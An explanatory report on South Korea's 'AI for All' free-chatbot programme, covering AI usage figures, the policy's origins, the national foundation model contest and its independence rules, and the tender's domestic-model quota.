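# South Korea's "AI for All" plan for a free AI chatbot for every citizen

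## How Koreans used AI before the plan, and how free AI became government policy

AI for All (모두의 AI, also translated "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government programme to give every citizen a free AI chatbot with no usage limits. The programme's operators are three consortia of companies, which are building the services mostly on AI models from Korean developers. The telephone companies SK Telecom and KT lead one consortium each, and Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messaging app, leads the third. Besides a general-purpose chatbot, the programme is to include public-service agents, which are AI systems that find government services a person qualifies for, check eligibility and file the application.

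As of 6 December 2026, the public could not yet use any of the three services. 유 (2026) reported in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* that a trial open only to selected users began on 16 October. The Ministry of Science and ICT has since set 15 December as the launch day for all three, according to 김 (2026) in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, published by ZDNet Korea.

Whether the services will stay free is less certain than the date. At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon presented free access as the programme's first advantage. President Lee Jae Myung, who had made AI for All a campaign pledge, disagreed. 김 (2026) reports in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* that Lee instead proposed giving citizens coupons for AI and letting companies earn more when more people choose them. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, quotes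 Lee as arguing that people treat free things as cheap goods, so users ought to pay something even if they get the money back.

### The technology and the two agencies

A chatbot answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. An agent also acts on the user's behalf. If a parent asks about a childcare allowance, a chatbot explains the rules, while an agent checks whether the parent qualifies, fills in the form and submits it. Both run on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on a broad range of data that can support many different services. Training one is expensive, and the South Korean government supports several Korean attempts through a separate contest, the national foundation model project.

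Every use of a model also costs money. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and the cost rises with the number of tokens. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit the arithmetic of AI. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, cites a benchmark from the American chipmaker Nvidia in which a single B200, the GPU that the government supplies to the operators, produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. Nam's own estimates assume that an average answer takes 500 tokens. An operator that offers unlimited free use cannot know in advance how many tokens it will have to supply.

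The ministry runs the programme. Bae, who heads the ministry, is also a deputy prime minister, which gives the project more weight in cabinet than a technology scheme would normally have. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) administers the tender and contracts for the ministry. Digital Today's *NIPA steps up national AI infrastructure expansion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency set out 92 support projects for the year, worth 3 trillion won (roughly $2 billion), and planned to add 15,000 GPUs to the 13,000 it had secured the year before.

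### How many Koreans used AI, and whose

The government relies on an estimate that 44.5% of the population, about 23 million people, use generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. Nam describes these people simply as users, while The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) calls them regular users and attributes the figure to the programme's official bidding documents.

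The word "regular" matters, as other ministry statistics show. 윤 (2026), in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*, reported that about 67% of Korean internet users use AI services, about 20% are heavy users, and 23% have never used AI. The share of Koreans counted as AI users could therefore be a fifth, somewhat less than half, or two thirds, depending on how much use is required. The 23% is the most important figure for a programme meant to reach people who do not use AI, and it is probably too low for the country as a whole because it leaves out everyone who is not online.

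Outside estimates vary just as widely. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, reported that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put the share of users at 40.6% in June 2026, up 3.5 percentage points in three months, which moved South Korea from sixteenth to twelfth in the world. By contrast, a poll of 802 adults in October found that only 7% had never used generative AI. The respondents came from an online panel and answered in an app, according to 안 and 최 (2026), in *[아이!써치] ①챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'⋯46% "이젠 검색엔진 덜 쓴다"*, writing for the news site iNews24. I would not read much into the 7%, because a poll of that kind can hardly reach the people least likely to use AI.

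Koreans overwhelmingly used foreign AI services. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's reading of the bidding documents, ChatGPT had 23.45 million Korean users, Google's Gemini 8.45 million, and Claude, from the American company Anthropic, 2.41 million. ChatGPT alone had slightly more users than the 23 million the government counts for generative AI as a whole, so the two figures must measure different things. Monthly app statistics normally include anyone who opens the app once in the month, and such a person may well not count as a regular user in a survey.

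Estimates of app use also vary by firm. WiseApp estimated that ChatGPT had 24.7 million monthly users in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reported that WiseApp's competitor Mobile Index estimated 18.76 million for October. That was about 770,000 more than in September, so the two firms' September estimates differed by nearly 7 million. Mobile Index leaves out people who use ChatGPT in a web browser, but WiseApp was ranking apps too, so browser use may not explain the gap. The 23.45 million in the bidding documents is much closer to WiseApp's estimates than to Mobile Index's and probably comes from WiseApp or a similar source.

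Gemini's 8.45 million is the least reliable of the three April figures. Mobile Index warns that its count of the separate Gemini app may differ from actual use because people can also reach Gemini through the general Google app. In the iNews24 poll, 59% of respondents said they used Gemini and 61% ChatGPT, while ChatGPT leads by almost three to one in the app figures.

Korean services were small by comparison. In the poll, 12% of respondents used SK Telecom's assistant A. (에이닷, pronounced "A-dot"), and its monthly users fell 42.5% over the year to October, to about 1.07 million, according to Mobile Index. Most use was fairly light, with 64% of respondents spending an hour or less a day with AI. The most common purpose was looking things up, at 60%, compared with 37% for office work and 12% for coding.

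장's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper on the Lee government's AI programme, reports that 51.8% of South Korean employees had used generative AI for their job, compared with 26.5% in the United States. But it counts only one "notable" AI model from South Korea in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Most of the government's next steps came against this background of heavy use and little domestic production.

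### Why the counts of paying users disagree

Published figures for how many Koreans pay for AI range from 1.8 million to "a quarter of Koreans". The Next Web attributes the 1.8 million figure to the bidding documents but names no survey, so it is unclear what people were asked or whether the figure includes subscriptions that employers pay for. Another published figure, about 2 million, is most likely the same number rounded up.

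Incross, a marketing company in the same group as SK Telecom, surveyed 2,000 people aged 15 to 69 on their use of digital media and published the results on 30 October 2026. Eight in ten used generative AI, and about one in four paid for it (홍, *국민 10명 중 8명 AI 쓴다...유료 결제는 4명 중 1명꼴*, 2026). Those who paid spent an average of about 36,000 won a month, roughly $25 (이데일리, *“생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'*, 2026).

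"A quarter of Koreans" is too broad, because the sample includes no children and nobody over 69. South Korea has nearly 40 million people aged 15 to 69. A quarter of them would be close to 10 million paying users, or about 8 million if the quarter refers only to people who use AI. Both estimates are more than four times the figure in the bidding documents, and six months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference.

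The high figure is hard to believe when compared with revenue. If eight million people each paid 36,000 won a month, they would spend about $200 million monthly. Yet the ChatGPT app's total revenue from South Korea since its launch was also about $200 million, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that 윤 reported in June. The comparison is loose because app revenue excludes web subscriptions and other companies' products, but those would have to be enormous to explain the gap. Some respondents may have answered yes because they had paid once and stopped, or had a paid plan through an employer or phone contract. The 1.8 million figure fits the revenue data better, although its origin is unclear.

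The Sensor Tower data also show that South Korea accounted for 1.5% of the ChatGPT app's downloads, twenty-first in the world, but 5.4% of its revenue, second only to the United States. Even so, surveys and bidding documents both show that the large majority of Korean users already paid nothing. AI for All would therefore compete for most of its users with foreign products that were also free, at least up to their usage limits.

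### From a campaign pledge to a tender

Lee connected AI with public welfare before becoming president. In March 2025, as leader of the opposition Democratic Party, Lee discussed AI with experts on a YouTube channel and returned to an older theme, the "basic society", in which the community guarantees everyone's basic livelihood. Such a society needs money, Lee said, "and I believe AI will open that path". Lee's example, in the headline of asiae.co.kr's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges..."*, was a Korean Nvidia with 30% of its shares owned by the people. The idea at this stage was to share the wealth from AI, which is a different and much more expensive benefit than a free chatbot.

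AI was also the subject of Lee's first election pledge, on 14 April 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *Support for AI to rise significantly, South Korea's leading presidential candidate says*). Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development* describes the main promise that day, a plan to invest 100 trillion won and make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, which Lee presented during a visit to FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips. The free service was part of the same campaign, but early English-language reports covered it far less than the 100 trillion won. By 20 July, when Financial News' *[Interview] Heo Eun-ah, National Planning Committee Member* (2025) appeared, the service had its present name and was among Lee's election pledges. Heo's committee, which did the work of a presidential transition team, was to carry it out, and Heo said that the policy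 and the infrastructure, such as the power supply, were being designed.

The criticism started during the campaign. AI had become the leading issue, and candidates were promising to invest hundreds of trillions of won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025). Experts in asiae.co.kr's *[Policy Analysis] 'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'* dismissed all the main candidates' promises, which included a 100 trillion won fund and 50,000 GPUs, as "all talk, no concrete plans". That was a fair criticism of Lee's free chatbot at the time, and the government did not publish rules for it until July 2026.

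Other critics doubted that South Korea needed its own AI when it could use American products. Lee, by then president, replied at a ceremony for a data centre in Ulsan in June 2025 that one might as well say Koreans need not farm because Vietnam has plenty of cheap rice (Financial News, *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?*, 2025). His comparison supports developing AI in Korea, but not making it free. A government could fund Korean models for security reasons and still leave citizens to pay for whichever chatbot they prefer.

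In September 2025 the pledge entered the government's official programme, a list of 123 national policy tasks. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), a survey of government AI funding by a professor at Korea University, describes the tasks that concern AI. The groundwork for AI for All is listed with support for Korean models, the spread of AI in industry and help for start-ups, which places the free chatbot closer to industrial policy than its name suggests. The "AI basic society" is a separate task, number 23. Its stated purpose is public safety and a better quality of life for all, and it includes work on AI ethics and digital security. It bears little resemblance to Lee's March idea of a livelihood paid for by AI. The ministry is responsible for both tasks.

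The same month, Lee opened the National AI Strategy Committee, a body under the president that steers AI policy across the ministries. He called a place among the top three AI nations "a core survival strategy", as quoted in Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). The committee spent three months and about a hundred meetings on a draft, which it finished in November. The final AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), came out in February 2026 and is also the government's basic plan for AI until 2028. It has three pillars: an ecosystem for AI innovation, the conversion of the whole country to AI, and a Korean contribution to a "global AI basic society". These are divided into twelve fields of work, of which AI models are the fourth and the AI basic society is the eleventh.

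The government's AI budget for 2026 was roughly 10 trillion won, or about $7 billion, and 김 of Korea University puts the ministry's own AI projects at 5.1 trillion won. For 2027, the plan's first full year, the government has allocated 250 billion won to AI for All, according to mt.co.kr's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). That is about a fortieth of the total AI budget for 2026.

By the spring of 2026 a boom in AI chips had revived the argument about who should gain from the technology. In May a deputy prime minister said the benefits of AI must reach the wider public, while the union at Samsung, one of the country's two big makers of memory chips, was preparing to strike over the division of AI profits. On 10 June Lee went further, telling a British business publication that returning part of the "excess profits" to citizens would take a new mechanism, such as a basic income, according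 to 한 (2026), *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"*. A week later the president urged the G7 summit in France to share the benefits of AI among all countries, according to the government's *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026).

Lee was also growing impatient about the chatbot. According to 윤, he reportedly asked in private why South Korea still had no AI service of its own with tens of millions of users. On 13 July Bae presented the plan at the National Fiscal Strategy Meeting and said that all citizens should learn AI the way they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. The ministry opened the tender the same day.

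### Do chip taxes pay for it?

The Next Web presents the tender as following through on the May statement and says South Korea is funding its AI ambitions from a "chip tax windfall", the extra tax on the profits of Samsung and its rival SK Hynix. The article cites no source for this, and there is little evidence for it. The pledge predates the dispute over chip profits by more than a year. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), the government's English summary of the July announcement, lists the plan's two aims as reducing reliance on foreign AI and narrowing the digital divide, not sharing out profits.

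The funding for AI for All does not appear to be tied to taxes on chipmakers. The 2027 figure of 250 billion won appears in a project proposal that a lawmaker's office obtained from the ministry, and the published account of the proposal mentions no such tie. In June, a month before the tender opened, Lee was still saying that the country needed a mechanism for returning excess profits. Higher profits at Samsung and SK Hynix do raise the government's tax revenue, but they help pay for AI for All only in the sense that they help pay for everything in the budget. Under the tender, operators must also match the government's GPU support with their own money.

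## What counts as a Korean model

AI for All operators must use domestic models for at least half of their service. The government already had a test for which models are domestic, from the national foundation model project, the ministry's contest for Korean model developers. The ministry has eliminated three of the six teams so far. One of the three, led by the search company Naver, failed because its model contained parts that another developer had trained.

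### The contest

The ministry wanted to make the country less dependent on foreign models technologically, culturally and economically, according to law firm Shin & Kim's overview, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The ministry gives the teams GPUs, help paying for data and the right to call themselves "K-AI companies". Every six months until 2027, it tests their newest models and reduces the number of teams. NIPA and the Telecommunications Technology Association oversee the contest, The Investor reported.

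Five teams began work in August 2025, according to ETRI, a state research institute on one of the teams. Their leaders were Naver's cloud company, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, an offshoot of a video-game company.

GPUs are the main prize. A team could use about 500 B200s in the second half of 2025 and 768 in the first half of 2026, and the three remaining teams are due to get around 1,000 each, according to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*. At a briefing on 18 August, the ministry estimated that renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won ($28 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

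### What "from scratch" means

A foundation model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each round to reduce the errors. By the end, the weights hold everything the model has learned.

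Fine-tuning starts from weights that someone else has trained and adjusts them with a much smaller amount of new text. A Korean company could fine-tune a Chinese open model to write excellent Korean for a small fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch, but the Chinese developer would have done nearly all of the training.

Teams in the contest must initialise their model's weights and then train those weights themselves. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained this requirement in a January 2026 briefing, which Inven Global transcribed in *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He encouraged teams to use open-source work but said they could not free-ride on "someone else's training experience". A company may therefore copy a foreign model's published design, as long as it trains its own weights.

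Upstage started its second contest model with 5.69 billion weights from its own previous model, 2.3% of the total, and set nearly all the rest to random values, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). In a trial on a slightly smaller version, the reused weights cut the text needed to reach a given error rate from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The full training run used about 12 trillion tokens, so this saving came at the very beginning and may have shrunk later. Upstage passed the independence check, so "from scratch" evidently allows a company to reuse weights that it trained itself.

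The test is looser about training text. SK Telecom used "stronger open-source models" as well as its own to write some of the training text for its latest model, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage reports in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) that open models wrote up to 64% of the text in the later phases of training its first contest model. A model trained on another model's writing indirectly picks up some of what that model learned, and the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Both companies passed the test, although this practice comes close to the free-riding that Ryu wanted to prevent.

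### Naver's encoders and the other first-round disputes

The ministry announced the first-round results on 15 January 2026. Teams could earn 40 points on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), 35 from experts and 25 from users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Most people had expected the ministry to drop one team, but it dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud.

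The case against Naver came from its own technical report, where the company wrote that it had taken the weights of its model's video and audio encoders unchanged from an existing open model. Encoders turn images or audio into numbers a language model can use. Ryu said that developers often use outside encoders, but that Naver had kept them "frozen", without training them further. Naver had failed the requirement to design and train the model itself, though it had not broken any licence.

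Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the model. The ministry did not take this into account because the explanation came too late. The two published accounts of Ryu's answer differ on whether Naver wrote during the evaluation (The Asia Business Daily) or after it had ended (Inven Global). Ryu added that, as far as the ministry knew, Naver had never asked beforehand whether the encoders were acceptable.

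Naver's defence was weak under the rule as Ryu stated it, since owning another encoder does not change who trained the one in the model. Naver had a better case that the rule was unclear. The ministry said its guidelines contained examples, but at the same briefing Ryu promised more detailed standards, including scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. Naver did not want another try, according to BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*.

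Upstage and SK Telecom also faced criticism, which Ryu said was about how they had cited their references. The experts agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming but not a reason to fail either company. After checking the technical reports, the ministry concluded that both had designed their models and trained the weights themselves.

Those reports show that the companies borrowed many design features. For its first contest model, SK Telecom took a memory-saving attention method from the Chinese company DeepSeek and based its stabilising technique on one in Google's Gemma models, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage kept parts of its model's layout close to those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5. None of this breaks the rule. But a check that relies on what companies write about their own models is more likely to catch the honest ones,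 and Naver lost its place over something it had disclosed.

### Why the benchmark winner went out

Motif Technologies, a start-up of about 30 people, filled one of the vacant places through an open call. Ryu had suggested that the ministry might grade teams on how much training they had done themselves, but it did not do so in the second round. The outside experts only checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Independence had earned points in the first round, but now a model that barely meets the standard loses no points for it.

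LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced on 18 August 2026, and Motif was eliminated. The four teams averaged 22.5 of 40 points on benchmarks, 28.8 of 35 from experts and 17.6 of 25 from users. The ministry published all the scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*).

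| Team | International benchmark (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Heads of AI start-ups (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

The international benchmark is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Motif scored 47.4 on it, about 13 points above the average of the other three. To fit the index into 25 points, the ministry in effect divided each score by four, which reduced Motif's lead to 3.2 points. The best model in the world at the time would have received only about 15 of the 25 points.

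The published scores suggest that the 25 points from users were decisive, although Ryu told reporters that no single category had been. Without those points, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG AI Research 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. Ryu also said, correctly, that the public panel had not changed the outcome. Motif comes last even without the public's ten points, because the marks from either user panel alone were enough to put it there.

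Motif objected that ordinary users may favour a famous company if they know who made the model. The marks from the start-up heads weaken that argument. People who run AI companies ought to be less swayed by a brand, yet the 49 heads gave Motif an average of 2.8 on a scale of one to five, while the 185 members of the public gave it 2.9. The start-up heads tried the models on websites the teams supplied, so a slow or clumsy site could have lowered a team's marks whatever the quality of its model. A ZDNet Korea columnist, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, concluded that Motif had built a capable model that was not yet a product.

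Some of Motif's critics went further and said that its model was good only at benchmarks. Before the result, the industry had argued for days about "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to the tests used to judge it. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company replied that it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the test questions too closely to cope with new ones), and the ministry left the allegation out of the scoring. Such tuning is very hard to rule out from outside, so the finding does not prove that nobody did it.

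The four teams averaged 87% of the available points on the Korean benchmark and 38% on the international one, which makes the columnist 안 suspect that they all do better on familiar tests. But the two scales are not comparable, since the world's best model would have earned only about 61% on the international one. 안 argues more convincingly that the ministry was choosing organisations that could run and distribute a Korean model for years, which is closer to procurement than to a competition for the best model. The experts gave up to 15 of their 35 points for a model's wider effects, and they credited Upstage for planning to put its model on Daum, a web portal it was buying.

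The ministry will choose the final two teams early in 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. In January the plan was to choose them by the end of 2026. The format may change before the selection. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that the ministry now doubts it should spread GPUs over several companies and might put everything into one large model.

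### The models

SK Telecom's model series is A.X, LG's is EXAONE and Upstage's is Solar. Kakao has Kanana and KT has Mi:dm, but neither company led a team in the contest, so those two families were never examined in it.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | January 2026 | 519 | 33 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688 | 33 |
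| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | July 2026 | 750 | 37 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | January 2026 | 102 | 12 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July 2026 | 250 | 15 |
| Kanana-2, largest version | Kakao | in training, January 2026 | 155 | 17 |

All six use a mixture-of-experts design, which explains the difference between the last two columns. Most of the network consists of separate blocks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A.X K2 has 256 experts and selects eight per token, plus one that is always on. It needs enough memory for all 688 billion parameters but computes with only 33 billion, about 5%, for each token. SK Telecom also gave the model a mode that skips long chains of reasoning, so it can answer simple questions briefly and with less computation.

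Korean models also have a cost advantage, because models built mainly for English or Chinese tend to split Korean text into more tokens. By Upstage's measurements, foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar for the same Korean text.

LG's second contest model is more than three times the size of its first, and anyone may use it commercially, according to LG AI Research. LG and SK Telecom released their latest models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so other companies can download and change them and build services on them without asking permission. Upstage has also published the weights of the first Solar Open. In August, the public test version of Motif 3 could be used only for research and other non-commercial purposes.

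Kakao began releasing Kanana-2 openly in December 2025. A month later, it announced that it was still training the largest version, which it compared with one of Zhipu's smaller models (Kakao, 2026). It has also published a model with just 3 billion parameters, which Kakao's *kanana 2 3b base* (2026) describes as trained from scratch.

### How far behind they are

On 10 August 2026, the same columnist compared Motif with foreign models on the Artificial Analysis index in 안 (2026), *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*. Claude Opus 5 led with 60.7. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best open model with 51.1, and three other Chinese models scored just over 44. An early version of Motif 3 scored 44, and the version in the contest scored 47.4, the highest for any model outside the United States and China.

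The models that stayed in the contest had much lower scores. Solar Open 2 scored 37.4, A.X K2 35.0 and K-EXAONE 2.0 31.0, between 23 and 30 points behind Claude Opus 5 and well behind the best Chinese open models. These scores are from August, and developers release new models every few months, so the gap may be different by the planned December launch.

Readers of the companies' announcements could easily miss the gap. Upstage reported that Solar Open 2 had beaten closed foreign models on Korean tests. Those models were GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper and faster models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Upstage said so openly, but 안 notes that such a claim soon turns into "Korean AI beats OpenAI" as people repeat it.

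For AI for All, the results on multi-step tasks matter more than the overall index, because the plan's public-service agents have to do such tasks. In one test in the index, models use software tools to complete banking tasks. Solar Open 2 scored 19.6 and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 14.2, but even DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored only 25.8. On a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, A.X K2 scored 9.3, compared with 29.1 for Zhipu's older GLM-5.1.

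Korean models do much better on Korean knowledge and mathematics. A.X K2 scored 91.6 on a test of Korean language and culture, against about 89 for GLM-5.1. On a set of Korean office tasks, Solar Open 2 matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a model more than six times its size, although its developer, Upstage, wrote the test. A citizen may therefore notice no weakness when asking about a Korean custom, but probably will when asking an agent to complete a complicated application.

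### Why a model can lose the contest and still be domestic

At a briefing on the AI for All tender on 21 July, ministry official Lee Jong-geun said that models eliminated from the contest could still count towards the quota, because losing did not mean they had failed the independence criteria. A model can qualify if its company judges that it currently meets them, for instance because the company trained it from scratch, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

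The contest ranks models on many things besides independence, and Motif lost because users gave it low marks. Its model can still count as domestic, although an operator would need better terms than the August test licence to use it. The encoders that disqualified Naver's entry would still be a problem, but Naver could qualify with a model whose components it had all trained itself. Lee's wording lets the company judge first whether its model qualifies. That judgement matters more for Kanana and Mi:dm, which have never been through the contest, than for A.X, EXAONE or Solar.

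## The rules of the July 2026 tender

Unlike the national foundation model project, AI for All supports companies that build services on existing models, so bidders did not need to have trained their own. The ministry explained this at a briefing in Seoul on 21 July, eight days after opening the tender. More than 100 companies and organisations attended, according to 이 (2026), in *[현장] 흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다*.

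The ministry wanted two or three private companies with experience of serving the public directly, as Asia Today's *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026) reported on the opening day. Companies could bid alone or as a consortium. The ministry wanted several operators so that no single company would monopolise the service, according to Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*. Officials would choose between two and three after reading the proposals and seeing how many bidders looked capable, said Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, in 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*.

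Each bidder had to offer a general-purpose chatbot and a public-service agent, and to propose specialised agents that suited its own strengths. It also had to run AI for All as a separate service. An operator may connect this service to its existing products, but it may not just add a few functions to one of them. Lee Jong-geun warned that a company that only put a Korean model into an existing product would score badly. 이 says a separate app is required, but in 안's transcript Lee Jong-geun lets companies choose between an app and a website. The transcript is probably more reliable because it gives his whole answer.

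The public-service agent depends on systems that the operators do not control. To file an application, it has to connect to Government24 (the state's online service portal), the public MyData system (through which citizens share their official records) and the login services that verify users' identities. Companies at the briefing asked for technical standards and government help. Lee Jong-geun said only that the ministry was talking to the other ministries involved and would support the companies' requests. The companies therefore had to plan a December service before they knew exactly what it could connect to.

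### The timetable and the end date

Bids were due at 5 p.m. on 11 August. The ministry planned to choose the winners by the end of that month and sign contracts in early September. Beta versions were due in late September, about three weeks after the contracts, and the full services in December. Lee Jong-geun conceded that the schedule was tight, but argued that building a service on an existing model takes less time than developing the model.

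The beta requirement was also flexible, though the December date was firm. An operator that was ready could open its trial to the whole population in September, and others could start with a small group and let more people in later.

The deadline for bids was the first date to change. The tender closed at 5 p.m. on 18 August, a week later than planned, with six bidders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*. The ministry still announced the winners on 28 August, so it had a week less to evaluate the bids.

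Some reports give 2028 as the programme's final year and others give 2030. The evidence favours 2030. Asia Business Daily says government support ends on 31 December 2030, and 이 reports that the ministry still had to settle the form and amount of support for 2027 to 2030. *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것* (김, 2026) describes "five years" of infrastructure support, which fits the same date if 2026 counts as a full year, although the period from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is four years and four months.

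The first contract covers only those four months. Support after that depends on talks with other ministries and on whether the National Assembly approves the money. The 250 billion won proposed for 2027 includes the rent for about 2,000 B200s, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. But that proposal came out on 1 September, after the bids were in, so in August a bidder could work out the value of its support for only four of the 52 months. It also knew that the government intended to withdraw gradually once the operators had users and income of their own, as Kim and Han had reported in July.

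### The quota for Korean models

Operators must use domestic models for at least 50% of the service and domestic models from other companies for at least another 30%, which leaves at most 20% for foreign models. The ministry added the second requirement so that more than one Korean developer would benefit.

The guide for applicants sets a minimum of 80% domestic models, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, and Kim and Han give the same figure in their report on Bae's press conference the day before the briefing. A remark by Lee Jong-geun makes it less clear that the 50% and 30% requirements should be added together. He told companies without a model of their own that they could use other companies' domestic models for 50% or more, and that this would also meet the 30% requirement. Taken literally, this would let such a company use OpenAI's models for the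 other half of its service, but he was probably only reassuring companies that they could take part without a model.

The 30% rule also limits operators that have their own models. SK Telecom's A.X, for example, can do at most 70% of the work in the company's service, and only 50% if the company uses foreign models for the full 20%. The other Korean models need not be expensive. An operator can pay to use one through an API (a connection between two companies' software), negotiate access with the developer, or download an open model and run it on its own machines. The four teams then left in the foundation model contest were about to release their latest models openly, which the ministry cited as proof that bidders would have enough choice.

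Kong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, complained at the briefing that many people took the 20% as an allowance. He said operators should use domestic models first and foreign ones as little as possible. They may use foreign models only for functions that domestic models can hardly provide, such as very difficult reasoning or multimodal work, which combines text with images or sound. Bids with a higher domestic share scored higher, and heavy reliance on foreign models could count against a bidder. The government pays nothing towards the use of foreign models.

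It is hard to predict how strictly the ministry will apply the exception, because "difficult to provide" is a matter of degree. Korean models did poorly on tests of multi-step tasks, so an operator could argue that it needs a foreign model for the public-service agent, the part of the programme Bae has put first.

### Fifty per cent of what?

A share of a service could mean a share of its models, of the requests users send, or of the text the models produce. The ministry had not decided which measure to use when it briefed the bidders. Lee Jong-geun said it was considering output tokens, the tokens a model generates rather than those it receives, and described this as the most likely choice.

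A hypothetical service runs five models: two of its own, two from other Korean companies and one foreign. It receives 100 requests. The Korean models answer the 80 simple ones in 200 tokens each, and the foreign model answers the 20 hardest in 2,000 tokens each.

| Models | Number of models | Requests | Tokens per answer | Output tokens | Share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own | 2 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 18% |
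| Other Korean companies' | 2 | 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 11% |
| Foreign | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 71% |

The service is 80% Korean and meets every part of the quota when measured by models or requests, but it is only 29% Korean and fails badly when measured by output tokens. To get the foreign share of output tokens under 20%, the operator would have to send 15 of the 20 hard requests to Korean models, assuming their answers were as long as the foreign model's. Output tokens are therefore by far the strictest of the three measures for a service that uses its foreign model only for hard requests.

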